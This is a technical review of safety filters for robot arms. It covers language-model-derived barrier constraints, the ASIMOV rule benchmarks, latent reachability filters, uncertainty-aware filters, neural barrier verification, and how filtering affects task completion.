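The system first makes a 3D map of the scene, consisting of a point cloud and a label for every object. A depth camera takes about 50 to 200 images from known positions, and a segmentation model divides each image into objects. The system merges the pieces that belong to the same object in different images. It then compares each object with a list of category names and assigns the closest match, such as "laptop".

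Next, the system asks GPT-4o, a language model, about the object in the robot's hand and each object in the scene. The questions cover which spatial relationships would be unsafe, whether the robot should be more careful near that object, and whether the held object may rotate. For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation". For a dry sponge, none of these constraints apply. The system asks each spatial question several times and takes the majority answer.

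The third step turns the answers into mathematics. For "above", the system copies the laptop's points, lifts the copy beyond the robot's reach, and fits a smooth shape around both sets of points. This produces a column that stands on the laptop, and the hand may pass beside it but not through it. The shape is a superquadric, and its barrier function is

h = ((x/a)^(2/ε₂) + (y/b)^(2/ε₂))^(ε₂/ε₁) + (z/c)^(2/ε₁) − 1

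Here x, y and z are the hand's distances from the centre of the shape along its three axes, and a, b and c are the shape's half-widths. h is zero on the surface and negative inside the shape. If ε₁ and ε₂ are both 1, the shape is an ellipsoid, and smaller values make it more like a box. The system has similar constructions for "under", "around" and other relationships, 12 in all.

"Caution" changes the function α in the barrier condition. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues used α(h) = h² normally and h²/4 for the cautious setting, so from the same position the hand could approach the boundary only a quarter as fast. The rotation rule adds a penalty for turning the hand instead of a barrier, so the solution can still include rotation if other terms outweigh the penalty. Brunke and colleagues chose a penalty to make it less likely that the program has no solution, but it doesn't guarantee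 that the cup stays upright. The complete program also includes constraints against ordinary collisions and runs 45 times a second.

### Zero violations of its own rules

Brunke and colleagues tested the filter by having people steer a Franka FR3 arm through scenes with books, a laptop or balloons while it held different objects. They used 40 recorded movements for each method and measured the share of time steps in which the robot violated any constraint. The table shows five of the eight combinations.

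| Held object | Scene | No filter | Collision filter only | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge | Books | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water | Books | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Cup of water | Laptop and books | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Lit candle | Balloons and paper towel | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Knife | Balloons and paper towel | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

A filter that prevents only collisions is enough for the sponge but does almost nothing to keep a candle out from under a balloon. The semantic filter had no violations in any combination. But the test counted only violations of constraints the system had generated itself, so the result is evidence that the filter enforces its constraints, but the test didn't check whether they were correct.

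Brunke and colleagues also trained policies for five dangerous jobs in a real kitchen, including putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove. In five trials of each, the semantic filter stopped the robot before it reached the forbidden region, while the collision filter let it continue. People who steered the arm to carry a bottle worked slightly faster with the semantic filter, completing 132 tasks an hour compared with 120 without it. *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gu, Cheng and Gao, 2026) has since proposed the same kind of filter for a VLA that controls two arms.

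Whether the list is correct depends on the language model. Brunke and colleagues wrote a test set of more than 50 constraints that they considered right and compared GPT-4o's answers with it. When they asked for all constraints at once, the model listed 78% of the right ones, and only 29% of the constraints it listed were right. When they asked about one pair at a time, it listed 99% of the right ones, and 60% of its constraints were right. At those rates, a scene that needs 50 constraints would get nearly all of them plus about 33 that it doesn't need. They had also adjusted the prompt until they were satisfied with the accuracy on their validation data, so the model may do worse in a new kitchen.

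The map assumes that nothing moves except what the robot is holding. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) derives the safe region from the camera image instead. A vision-language model generates rules from the image using four relations: "on", "near", "around" and "between". A "between" rule could, for example, keep a robot from driving between two people. A segmentation model finds the pixels for each thing named in the rules, and depth camera readings give their 3D positions. The barrier function is the distance to the edge of the resulting safe region.

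Both systems express danger as a region that the robot must not enter. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) lists constraints that don't fit this form well, such as not destabilising a stack or not toppling an object indirectly. Whether a stack of plates falls depends on how the robot pulls out the lowest one, and a column or box around the stack can't represent that. The paper proposes having a vision-language model judge whether a state counts as a failure, or label examples to train a smaller network to do so.

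### Rules by the thousand

Someone still has to decide which rules a language model should apply and check that it applies them. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV project tries to do both at scale. Sermanet and colleagues start from an ordinary photograph of a home or office. A vision-language model proposes a change that adds danger, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator draws it. The vision-language model then invents situations for the new image, writes good and bad instructions for each, and writes rules that would exclude the bad ones. The project also generates questions and rules from hospital injury reports. The full collection contains about 2.9 million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 of them.

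Developers put the rules, called a "constitution", in the prompt of the model that directs the robot. Generated rules are often too crude. A general ban on chainsaws, for example, would be wrong because it is reasonable for a demolition robot to grasp one to cut a table leg, though not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. Sermanet and colleagues therefore have a model amend its own rules to allow for such distinctions. For one constitution, this raised agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The highest agreement for any constitution was 84.3%.

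A barrier-function filter can't use a constitution directly, because the constitution is text and the filter needs a formula. A planner can use the rule "Do not leave the kitchen with the stove on" to reject an instruction, but the rule doesn't define a boundary that a robot's hand could approach, so it has to be applied before the movement starts. The filter could enforce other rules, like keeping a knife away from people, if a system like that of Brunke and colleagues translated them into formulas.

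*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can apply a rule to what they see. Its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, includes 164 images, each with a rule about the robot, such as a 10 kg limit for each arm. The model has to point to the objects it may handle, and it breaks the rule if any point lands on an excluded object. The leading models of September 2025 broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases, and rules about the shape and type of gripper caused the most errors. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did much better with written descriptions of accidents, identifying the type of danger 92.3% of the time on average. With video, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 40 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 27.

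A filter relies more on images than on descriptions, so the weaker results are the relevant ones. Those results come from models that are now a year old. Jindal and colleagues showed that some of the errors are easy to correct. They trained a robotics model on only 200 examples in which it had to list every object and check each one against the rule. Its violation rate was then lower than that of any other model they tested.

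The latest version of the benchmark is ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It tests whether a planner that directs a VLA refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Parada also claims that the new planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is Google DeepMind's safest robotics model at following safety constraints and noticing people nearby, but the announcement gives no scores. The company's safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, warns that the feature that stops the robot when someone approaches is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

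A model that recognises a danger may not act on it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews tests in which models plan household tasks. In one of them, SafeAgentBench, the models rejected only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. In another, even models that perceived the scene well refused almost nothing. This is an argument for connecting a language model to a filter, because the model then only has to name the danger, and the filter's quadratic program adjusts the robot's actions to avoid it.

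Some dangers appear only while the robot is working, even after an ordinary instruction. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) criticises existing rule-based guards for responding to danger by aborting the task. If a robot is cooking and a towel slides towards the burner, stopping the arm won't prevent a fire. The robot has to move the towel or turn off the heat, and a filter that makes the smallest possible change to each command will do neither unless the policy proposes it.

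### Rules from the person in the room

A robot's owner knows things that no general rulebook contains, such as which vase was a wedding present. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets a person tell a moving robot what to avoid, such as a coffee spill or the area behind caution tape. A vision-language model finds the place in the camera image and adds it to the unsafe region. The system then updates a Hamilton-Jacobi reachability filter, starting from the previous solution to save time. This works for a robot that drives around, because its state has few variables, but reusing the previous solution wouldn't make the grid calculation possible for a seven-joint arm.

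Some unwanted outcomes are easier to show than to describe. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) lets the user provide an image of the state to avoid. It builds on latent safety filters, which work in the internal state space of a learned world model. The world model converts the user's image and the current camera image into lists of numbers. Another small network keeps the information relevant to the constraint, and the system measures how similar the two results are. If the robot's proposed action would lead to a state from which it can't avoid coming too close to the forbidden one, a fallback policy takes over. During training, any image from the robot's past can serve as the forbidden state, so users can later change the constraint without retraining the filter.

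Agrawal and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the threshold for "too similar". They label pairs of images as showing the same failure or not, then choose a threshold that catches at least 90% of new matching pairs. Like other conformal guarantees, this one requires the new pairs to resemble the calibration data. It covers the similarity measure, not the learned prediction of what the robot can still avoid.

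In a simulation with a car that had to stay out of a given area, AnySafe succeeded in 92.4% of runs, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained for one fixed area. The flexibility therefore did not lower the success rate, but 7.6% of the runs failed even though a safe path existed from every starting point. On a real Franka arm that swept chocolates across a table, Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 movements that pushed the chocolates towards a forbidden area. AnySafe kept them at the required distance in more than 98% of states. When the image showed an area between two that had their own fixed filters, AnySafe detected the danger but none of the fixed filters did.

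An image can leave unclear what is forbidden, though. A picture of chocolates in the left corner could mean that nothing may go into that corner, that chocolates may not, or that the brush may not. In the sweeping test, Agrawal and colleagues settled this in advance by training the similarity measure on the objects' positions, so the user could choose only which positions to forbid. They also acknowledge that AnySafe has so far adapted only to images seen in the world model's training, so a user can't rely on it to forbid something the robot has never seen, such as a cracked glass.

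### Missing rules and surplus rules

A missing constraint produces no error message. The quadratic program still has a solution, h stays positive, and the log of a robot about to pour water on a laptop looks the same as that of a robot doing its job well. If a household needed 300 constraints and a language model found 99% of them, three would be missing, and nobody would know which. A wrong label in the map has a similar effect, because if the system labels a laptop as a book, the language model gives the right constraints for a book instead of those for a laptop.

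Surplus constraints are easier to notice because they stop the robot from doing things. Suppose the robot must put a cup of water on the desk next to the laptop, and the language model has ruled out "around" as well as "above". The robot stops in front of the laptop and stays there, because the constraint keeps cancelling the policy's forward movement. Sermanet and colleagues recall a robot in Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" that circles a pool endlessly because its orders and its rule of self-protection balance each other. Several surplus columns around one desk can also leave the program with no solution.

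The prompts of Brunke and colleagues lean toward accepting surplus rules in order to miss fewer real ones, but those rules can make a robot stop, and stopping isn't always safe. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that an arm with a heavy load may have to secure it first, and that abandoning a protective action halfway can increase the original risk. A robot that lifts a pot off a burner and then finds every place to put it forbidden has to hold the pot in the air until someone intervenes. Asking a person, which ASIMOV-Agentic rewards, is a better response when there is time to wait for an answer.

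### Limits on force

When a robot wipes a table, closes a drawer or hands someone a cup, it has to touch things. A keep-out zone around the table forbids the task, and removing the zone leaves the table with no protection at all. The robot could then press on it with 5 newtons or 200. What the filter needs is a limit on the contact force F, for example

h = F_max − F

If the surface behaves like a spring with stiffness k, pressing into it at speed v increases the force at a rate of kv. With a gain of γ, the barrier condition becomes

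v ≤ γ(F_max − F)/k

With a force limit of 20 newtons and a gain of 10 per second, the filter lets the hand touch soft foam with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre at up to 0.4 m/s, but a hard cup with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre at only 0.02 m/s. If the filter uses the foam's stiffness for the cup, the force passes 20 newtons after 5 milliseconds, and at 100 corrections a second it could reach 40 newtons before the next correction. The filter needs the object's stiffness before contact, which a camera can't measure directly.

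The filter also needs a limit on force, which is lower for an egg than for a tin. For contact with people, published standards offer a starting point. Jindal and colleagues cite ISO 10218-1:2025, which covers the physical hazards of industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification with guidance on limiting the power and force of robots that work beside people. For eggs, wine glasses and sticking drawers, a person or a model has to supply the limit. AEGIS, KNOWS, VLPSA and the multi-link shield restrict where and how fast the robot moves, but not how much force it applies. KNOWS passes the command to open or close the gripper through unchanged, so it does not stop the VLA from squeezing a wine glass too hard.

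## Can a barrier be learned for hazards that have no formula?

A robot that picks up an open bag of sweets by its closed end will spill them. It might also tear the bag, or topple a stack of plates while reaching past it. A person can recognize these failures in a camera image, but no distance formula describes them. The robot has to touch the bag, and whether it spills anything depends on how the sweets slide inside. To write h by hand, an engineer would need the position of every sweet and a model of crumpling plastic.

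In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) proposed a latent safety filter that works inside a learned world model. A classifier trained on labelled images replaces the formula for danger. The filter, which is the method behind AnySafe, is based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability but uses reinforcement learning instead of the grid calculation.

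### When is it too late?

A spill becomes unavoidable before it becomes visible. Once the robot has yanked up the closed end of the bag, the sweets are already sliding towards the opening, and slowing down no longer helps. Reachability analysis finds such states. It starts from a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative in failure states and positive everywhere else, and computes a value function V(s), the lowest margin the robot will ever reach from state s if it does its best to stay safe. V satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

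V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(s') }

s' is the state one time step after the robot takes action a in state s. The maximum picks the action with the safest future, and the minimum keeps the worst moment, whether now or later. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a robot can make up for a spill by finishing the job quickly, but with a minimum, nothing it does afterwards can offset the spill.

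Suppose ℓ is 1 while all the sweets are in the bag and −1 once any have fallen out. After a hard yank, every action leads to a spill, so V = min{1, −1} = −1 although nothing has spilled yet. One step earlier, the robot can either keep pulling, which leads to that state, or lower the bag, which leads to a state with V = 1. At this earlier step, V = min{1, max(−1, 1)} = 1 because the robot can still avoid a spill, provided that it lowers the bag now.

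### Learning the state, the failure and the value

The first step is to train the world model on recordings of the robot's camera images and actions. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and a transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Neither requires a definition of a sweet, because the training only has to capture how the scene tends to change.

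Next, a person labels each recorded image as a failure or safe, and a small network learns to compute ℓ(z) from these labels. Training penalises the network for giving a failure image a positive score or a safe image a negative one. The designer therefore defines a spill with labelled images instead of a formula.

The third step solves the Bellman equation inside the world model. One network, the critic, estimates V, while another, the actor, learns the action that keeps V highest. They practise in imagined rollouts, sequences of predicted latent states that start from a real recorded image, so this training spills no more real sweets. It also needs no demonstrations of how to rescue a bag. The equation they solve is slightly different from the exact one:

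V(z) = (1 − λ)ℓ(z) + λ min{ ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z')] }

E stands for the average over the world model's predictions, which may be random. The discount factor λ, a number just below 1, mixes in a little of the current margin. This makes repeated updates converge to a single solution, but it also limits how far ahead the filter can detect a hazard. If the margin is 1 before a spill and −1 when it happens, a state n steps before an unavoidable spill has the value 1 − 2λⁿ. With λ = 0.95, that value is negative only when the spill is at most 13 steps away, or about 0.9 seconds at 15 steps per second.

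In the last step, while the robot works, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the policy's proposed action and looks up that state's value. The robot executes the action if the value is above a threshold τ, and otherwise executes the actor's safest action. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy set τ to 0.3 on their real robot to allow for numerical errors and delays. A positive threshold also restores some foresight, since in the example it would trigger the filter 20 steps ahead instead of 13.

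### A car, three blocks and a bag of sweets

The first test used a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. The latent filter received only overhead images and the car's heading. It wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. From 250 starting states in which the exact solution could still avoid the obstacle, the filter's safest actions avoided it in 240. A learned filter with access to the car's true position and dynamics succeeded in 246, so working from images lowered the success rate only slightly in this test.

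When the training data contained no right turns, the filter also classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could keep the car safe. This gap made the filter too restrictive, but other gaps make it too permissive.

In the second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a collision filter would have ruled out the task. The policy was trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, but without the filter it still toppled one in 18 of 50 runs. With the filter, it toppled one in 10 runs and lifted the green block safely in the other 40. Chance could explain part of this difference. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, after they had fallen.

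For the hardware test, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy recorded a Franka arm handling an open bag of Skittles. They collected 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 safe lifts and 150 spills. They trained a deliberately bad policy by demonstrating lifts from the closed end of a bag that they had secretly sealed. On an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. Three of those 4 spills were of a single sweet. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

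The same filter worked with bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With one of these bags, the filter started to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy suspect that the encoder recognised the new bag as a bag of sweets, while the transition model still predicted the motion of the original bag.

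### From a switch to a barrier

The filter described so far is a switch. Either the policy controls the robot or the fallback does, and the fallback only tries to stay safe, so it has no interest in lifting the bag. In theory the value function V can also serve as a barrier that changes the policy's action as little as possible, but Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that a V learned in this way works poorly for that purpose. They write the barrier filter as

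minimise ‖a − a_nom‖ over a, subject to Q(z, a) − τ ≥ c(V(z) − τ)

Q(z, a) is the value after the robot takes action a. The constant c lies between 0 and 1 and plays the same role as the gain in the ordinary barrier condition. If c is 0.9, the robot may use at most a tenth of its remaining margin in each step.

A barrier filter needs V to fall gradually as danger approaches. A yes-or-no classifier gives nearly the same score to a bag lying flat on the table and to one that is about to spill, and the score drops sharply only at the boundary. V then has the same shape, so almost every action looks equally safe until the last moment, when almost none looks safe. A switch can still work because it needs only one comparison and a fallback, but a barrier filter has to rank the actions in between.

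Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove a bound on how steep V can be:

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − λ)/(1 − λL_f) }

The Lipschitz constants L_V and L_ℓ are the steepest slopes of the value function and the margin. L_f is the largest factor by which the distance between two nearby states can grow in one step under the same action. A smooth margin therefore guarantees a smooth value function. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that a steep margin makes the value function steep, and the evidence that steep margins cause trouble comes from the experiments. The theorem also requires λL_f to be less than 1. With a discount factor λ of 0.99, distances may grow by only about 1% per step. This condition fits toppling poorly, because two blocks with almost the same tilt can end up one standing and one fallen.

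The remedy changes the margin network's training but needs no new labels. The method picks a safe latent state and a failed one, chooses a random point on the straight line between them, and penalises the network if its slope there differs from a set value. The margin then declines steadily from safe to failed, which gives the filter a slope it can use, although half the margin does not necessarily mean half the danger. In the simulated car test, this cut the largest jump in the margin between two time steps by 86%, and the classifier remained as accurate as before.

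The critic also needs different training data. The original method trains it only on the actor's cautious actions, which rarely include grasping or lifting the bag, yet a barrier filter has to evaluate exactly those actions. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues therefore fill half of the critic's training data with imagined rollouts of a policy that attempts the task. When they left these rollouts out and replayed an unsafe lift on the real arm, the filtered robot moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

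The filter samples thousands of actions near the policy's and the fallback's, discards those that violate the constraint, and executes the remaining one closest to the policy's action. It can't find this action with a quadratic program because the learned dynamics are not linear in the action. The critic scores 7,600 candidates in about 10 ms. Running each candidate through the world model first would be far slower, and doing so with 50 candidates used up the graphics card's memory.

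In simulation, the smooth barrier changed the car's steering by 1.1 on average when it intervened, compared with 2.0 for a switch that used the same value function. This is the reported 45% reduction. A switch built on the older classifier changed the steering by 1.5, so the reduction from the original design is about 27%. The results on the real arm were clearer. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions: one where the policy always spilled the sweets, one where it never did, and one where it usually did.

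| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier with classifier margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier with smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With the switch, the robot stalled whenever it would otherwise have spilled, so the success rate did not change. Only the smooth barrier let the robot complete lifts that would otherwise have ended in spills. There were no spills with any of the filters in 60 trials, but the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5%.

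The mixed training data means the new critic learns partly from one policy's behaviour, whereas the original filter could be attached to any policy. This is a drawback for robot foundation models, because the critic's estimates may be poor for the actions the policy proposes after a developer fine-tunes it. The latent-filter experiments in this section used human operators, replayed movements and networks trained for a single task as policies, and none used a VLA.

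### States the world model has never seen

A world model can make wrong predictions with high confidence. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with the simulated car. The training data never showed the car entering a forbidden region. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted images showed it vanishing from the region and reappearing somewhere safe. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive in.

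Their filter, UNISafe, treats ignorance as a kind of failure. Several small networks, each with different starting weights, learn to predict the next latent state. Where the training data is plentiful they agree, and where it is missing their guesses diverge. Each network also predicts how much the outcome varies by chance. UNISafe subtracts this part from the total uncertainty, because a bouncing sweet is unpredictable even to a model that has seen thousands of them. The remainder, u, measures what the model doesn't know. The margin becomes

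min{ ℓ(z), κ(u_max − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. It is negative if the state looks like a failure or if u exceeds the limit u_max. The rest of the method stays the same, so the value function now also identifies states from which the robot can no longer avoid unfamiliar territory, and the fallback steers away from them in time.

Seo and colleagues set the limit u_max by conformal prediction, using recordings kept out of training. This guarantees that the filter will rarely raise a false alarm in familiar situations, but not that it will detect unfamiliar ones, because nobody has a representative sample of situations that have never occurred. In a test where the car's training data contained no failures, the calibrated filter detected 95% of the unsafe states. Raising u_max by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

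They then simulated an arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
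| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without subtracting chance variation | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the plain latent filter, but it overrode the policy about five times as often, and most of the prevented failures became unfinished tasks. Without the subtraction, the filter also avoided chance variation (last row), which prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

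Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which the player pulls a block out of a tower without collapsing it. When they replayed 50 movements that had brought the tower down, it fell less often with UNISafe than with the plain filter.

UNISafe can still miss an error that all its networks share. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a world model may also be wrong about situations that resemble its training data, where u is low. The networks are separate from the world model and may not reflect what the world model has learned.

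### What pretrained vision models add

A robotics laboratory may have a thousand recordings, whereas a general vision model has learned from millions of images. Using such a model as the encoder, or backbone, is one way to save data, and the Skittles filter did this with DINOv2. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps by comparing five pretrained backbones in simulation. They counted the time steps per episode that the robot spent in a failure state.

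Filters were trained with each of the five pretrained backbones for three tasks. With the backbones frozen and the critic judging the proposed actions directly, 6 of the 15 filters had more violations than the unfiltered policy. When the backbones were fine-tuned along with the filter, only one of the 15 did. The most consistent backbone was a version of DINOv2 that summarises the whole image in one short vector. With fine-tuning, it reduced violations from 8.2 to 0.6 per episode for a simulated car and from 5.0 to 0.4 for a humanoid placing an apple in a bowl. The full set of DINOv2 features, about 75,000 numbers, did worse, perhaps because a value function is harder to learn over so many variables.

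In the third task, a car had to reach a goal among hazards. The same fine-tuned backbone cut violations from 61 to 31 per episode, but the share of episodes in which the car reached its goal fell from 100% to 26%. Fine-tuning also changes the latent states, so the world model trained on the old ones needs retraining before the filter can use its predictions.

Good failure recognition did not guarantee a good safety filter. The full DINOv2 features were among the best for classifying failure images, but when the critic judged the actions, no filter built on them had the fewest violations in any task. *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found no single best backbone across three ways of training a filter for driving. Developers can't choose a backbone from its image-recognition scores and have to test the complete filter.

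The complete filters of Tabbara and colleagues needed less than 20 ms per decision, fast enough for 50 decisions a second, so speed is not the obstacle. They took up between 275 and 611 MB.

### Learning from failures

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy state that a latent filter can prevent only outcomes that its world model can predict, so the training data has to include some failures. Their 150 spills were easy to collect because someone could put the sweets back in the bag. Seo and colleagues recorded 90 failures with the Jenga tower, which someone could rebuild. A torn bag or a broken plate has to be replaced after each failure, and nobody can collect examples of scalds this way. The failure must also be visible to the camera. If a hairline crack in a glass doesn't show up in the images, the classifier can't learn to detect it.

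The filter trained only on successes partly solves this problem. It treats anything unlike a successful run as dangerous, and it failed in 28% of runs, about as often as the plain latent filter whose training included failures (30%). But UNISafe, which used both kinds of information, failed in only 20% of runs.

Some hazards other than collisions have a formula, but a number needed to apply it, such as an object's weight, is unknown. For example, a grip slips when the sideways force on the contact reaches the friction coefficient times the force pressing the surfaces together. In *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) simulated two arms passing a box of unknown mass and friction. Their method simulates the whole planned movement once with the most likely values, finds the moments closest to slipping or overloading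 a motor, and recalculates only those moments with many other values. If the risk is too high, the robot can first make a small test movement to learn more about the box. The method needs no recorded failures, but it needs a physics engine that models the objects well, which is feasible for a rigid box and much harder for a bag of sweets. Johansson and colleagues tested it only in simulation and left the design of a safe fallback to others.

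### What a proof would have to cover

A latent filter uses learned approximations of the dynamics, the failure set and the value function. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy say that errors in any of the three leave the filter without a formal assurance. Even a perfectly computed value function would show only that the robot stays safe in its model of the world. UNISafe's statistical guarantee covers only the part of the filter that detects unfamiliar predictions.

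Researchers are working on the narrower problem of proving that a neural network is a valid barrier for dynamics they already know. The proof has to cover every state where the network's output is at least zero, so testing even a million states is not enough, because the barrier could fail at a state between them. Automated solvers can check all of these states exactly by searching for a counterexample, but they slow down quickly as the network or the number of state variables grows.

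*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen et al., 2025) replaces the exact search with conservative approximations. The method divides the state space into small regions. In each region, it encloses the network's output between two linear functions, does the same for the network's gradient and the robot's dynamics, and combines the results into a lower bound on the barrier condition. If that bound is at least zero throughout the region, the condition holds there. If not, the method divides the region further and repeats the check. It can handle larger networks than the exact solvers can.

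The number of regions is still a problem for latent filters. The latent state in the three-block simulation has 544 numbers, so halving the range of each number once produces 2^544 regions, or about 10^164. The method divides only the regions that need it, so the actual total could be smaller, but there is still little room for refinement. In the Skittles experiment, the latent state has 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers. The proof would also need reliable bounds on the dynamics, which the later Skittles filter models with a 19-million-parameter transformer.

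Safety proofs exist for some very large systems. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certifies a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. The proofs require the system to be monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. For example, if a road network stays below its danger level with 100 cars on every road, it also does so with 90. Checking the worst corner of a region is therefore enough to verify the whole region, and under mild conditions the number of simulator queries grows only in proportion to the number of variables. The method also requires that raising any variable in an unsafe state leaves the state unsafe.

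The block simulation's 544 numbers would fit easily within that record, while the Skittles model is about seven times too large. Neither qualifies, whatever its size, because the numbers in a latent state have no such order, and nothing in the training makes a larger value of one of them mean more danger. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but this requires separating the influences that push each variable up from those that push it down. Nobody has shown how to do that usefully for a world model learned from images.

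A proof about the learned dynamics would not have prevented the M&M's from spilling either. If the transition model predicts the motion of a soft bag but the real bag is stiff, a verified filter guarantees only that the predicted bag will not spill, and the real one can still tip over. Extending the guarantee to the real bag requires a bound on the world model's prediction error, and no one has such a bound for objects that were not in the training data.

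## Why does a corrected robot often fail its task?

When a safety filter changes a command, the policy has to finish the task from wherever the robot ends up, and often it can't. In SafeLIBERO's Object suite, Wilkinson and colleagues found that VLPSA raised the share of episodes that π0.5 completed without a collision from 20.8% to 38.2%. But the share it completed with or without a collision fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. In other tests, including those of AEGIS, filtering raised the success rate. The outcome depends on whether the policy can recover from where the filter sends the robot.

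### Off the demonstrated path

A VLA learns which movements go with which camera images and joint angles, generally from demonstrations on robots that had no filter. If the demonstrators always carried bowls low over the table, a filter that lifts the hand over a wine bottle causes a distribution shift, because the policy has little to imitate at that height. Hu and colleagues found that π0.5 with AEGIS could behave erratically at such heights and fail to return to its goal.

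In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested a Franka arm that had to put red blocks in a box while a person took green blocks from the same table. They plotted the path of the robot's hand and found that a barrier-function filter often pushed it out of the region covered by the demonstrations. The robot completed the task in 43% of runs with the filter, compared with 77% without it. When the policy did recover, it usually took a few seconds. A VLA with broader training might recover more often than this small policy, which was trained on 50 demonstrations of one task.

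Corrections also cause problems within a single chunk. On SafeLIBERO, π0.5 outputs a chunk of ten actions per call, and each action moves the hand relative to its current position. Suppose the first nine move the hand past a bottle and down to the rim of a bowl, and the tenth closes the gripper. If the filter raises the hand by 3 cm during the fourth action, the remaining movements continue from there, and the gripper closes 3 cm above the rim. If the actions were target positions instead, the fifth would send the hand back down towards the bottle, and the filter would have to intervene again.

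The next call uses new images, so the policy works from the arm's real position. However, its input doesn't include the filter's corrections, so it may propose the same approach the filter just blocked. Agarwal and Raghunathan list this missing feedback as a remaining weakness of their multi-link shield, which corrects about a quarter of all control steps. They suggest feeding the corrections back into the policy but haven't tested this.

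### When standing still is the closest safe command

A filter that looks only one step ahead can stop the robot for good, which is called a deadlock. Suppose the policy sends the hand at 0.3 m/s straight towards the middle of a wide box, with the goal behind it. As the hand approaches the box, the barrier condition reduces its forward speed to almost zero. The condition would allow the hand to move sideways, but the quadratic program minimizes the difference from the policy's command, and sideways motion would increase it. The hand therefore stops in front of the box and stays there for as long as the policy keeps commanding it forward.

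With a ball, a slightly off-centre approach usually avoids the deadlock, because part of the command already points along the surface and the hand slides around the ball. With a wide box or a pocket between two objects, the hand might have to move 15 cm sideways before it could go forward again, and throughout that detour, standing still would be closer to the policy's command than moving sideways.

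Wilkinson and colleagues saw unnecessary failures of this sort with VLPSA, particularly when the robot was holding something. In some episodes, the policy's immediate goal was unsafe, and only a longer plan would have worked. In others, the filter pushed the robot off its path, and the policy then tried to pick up an object the filter kept it from touching.

### How many failures does the filter cause?

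Agarwal and Raghunathan report that the share of episodes with neither a collision nor a completed task rose from 1.50% to 21.94% when their filter guarded the hand, wrist and forearm. Most of that increase isn't a loss of performance. The table converts their rates for stationary obstacles into episode counts out of 1,600.

| Outcome | π0.5 alone | With multi-link filter |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without a collision | 241 | 846 |
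| Unfinished without a collision | 24 | 351 |
| Completed with a collision | 719 | 140 |
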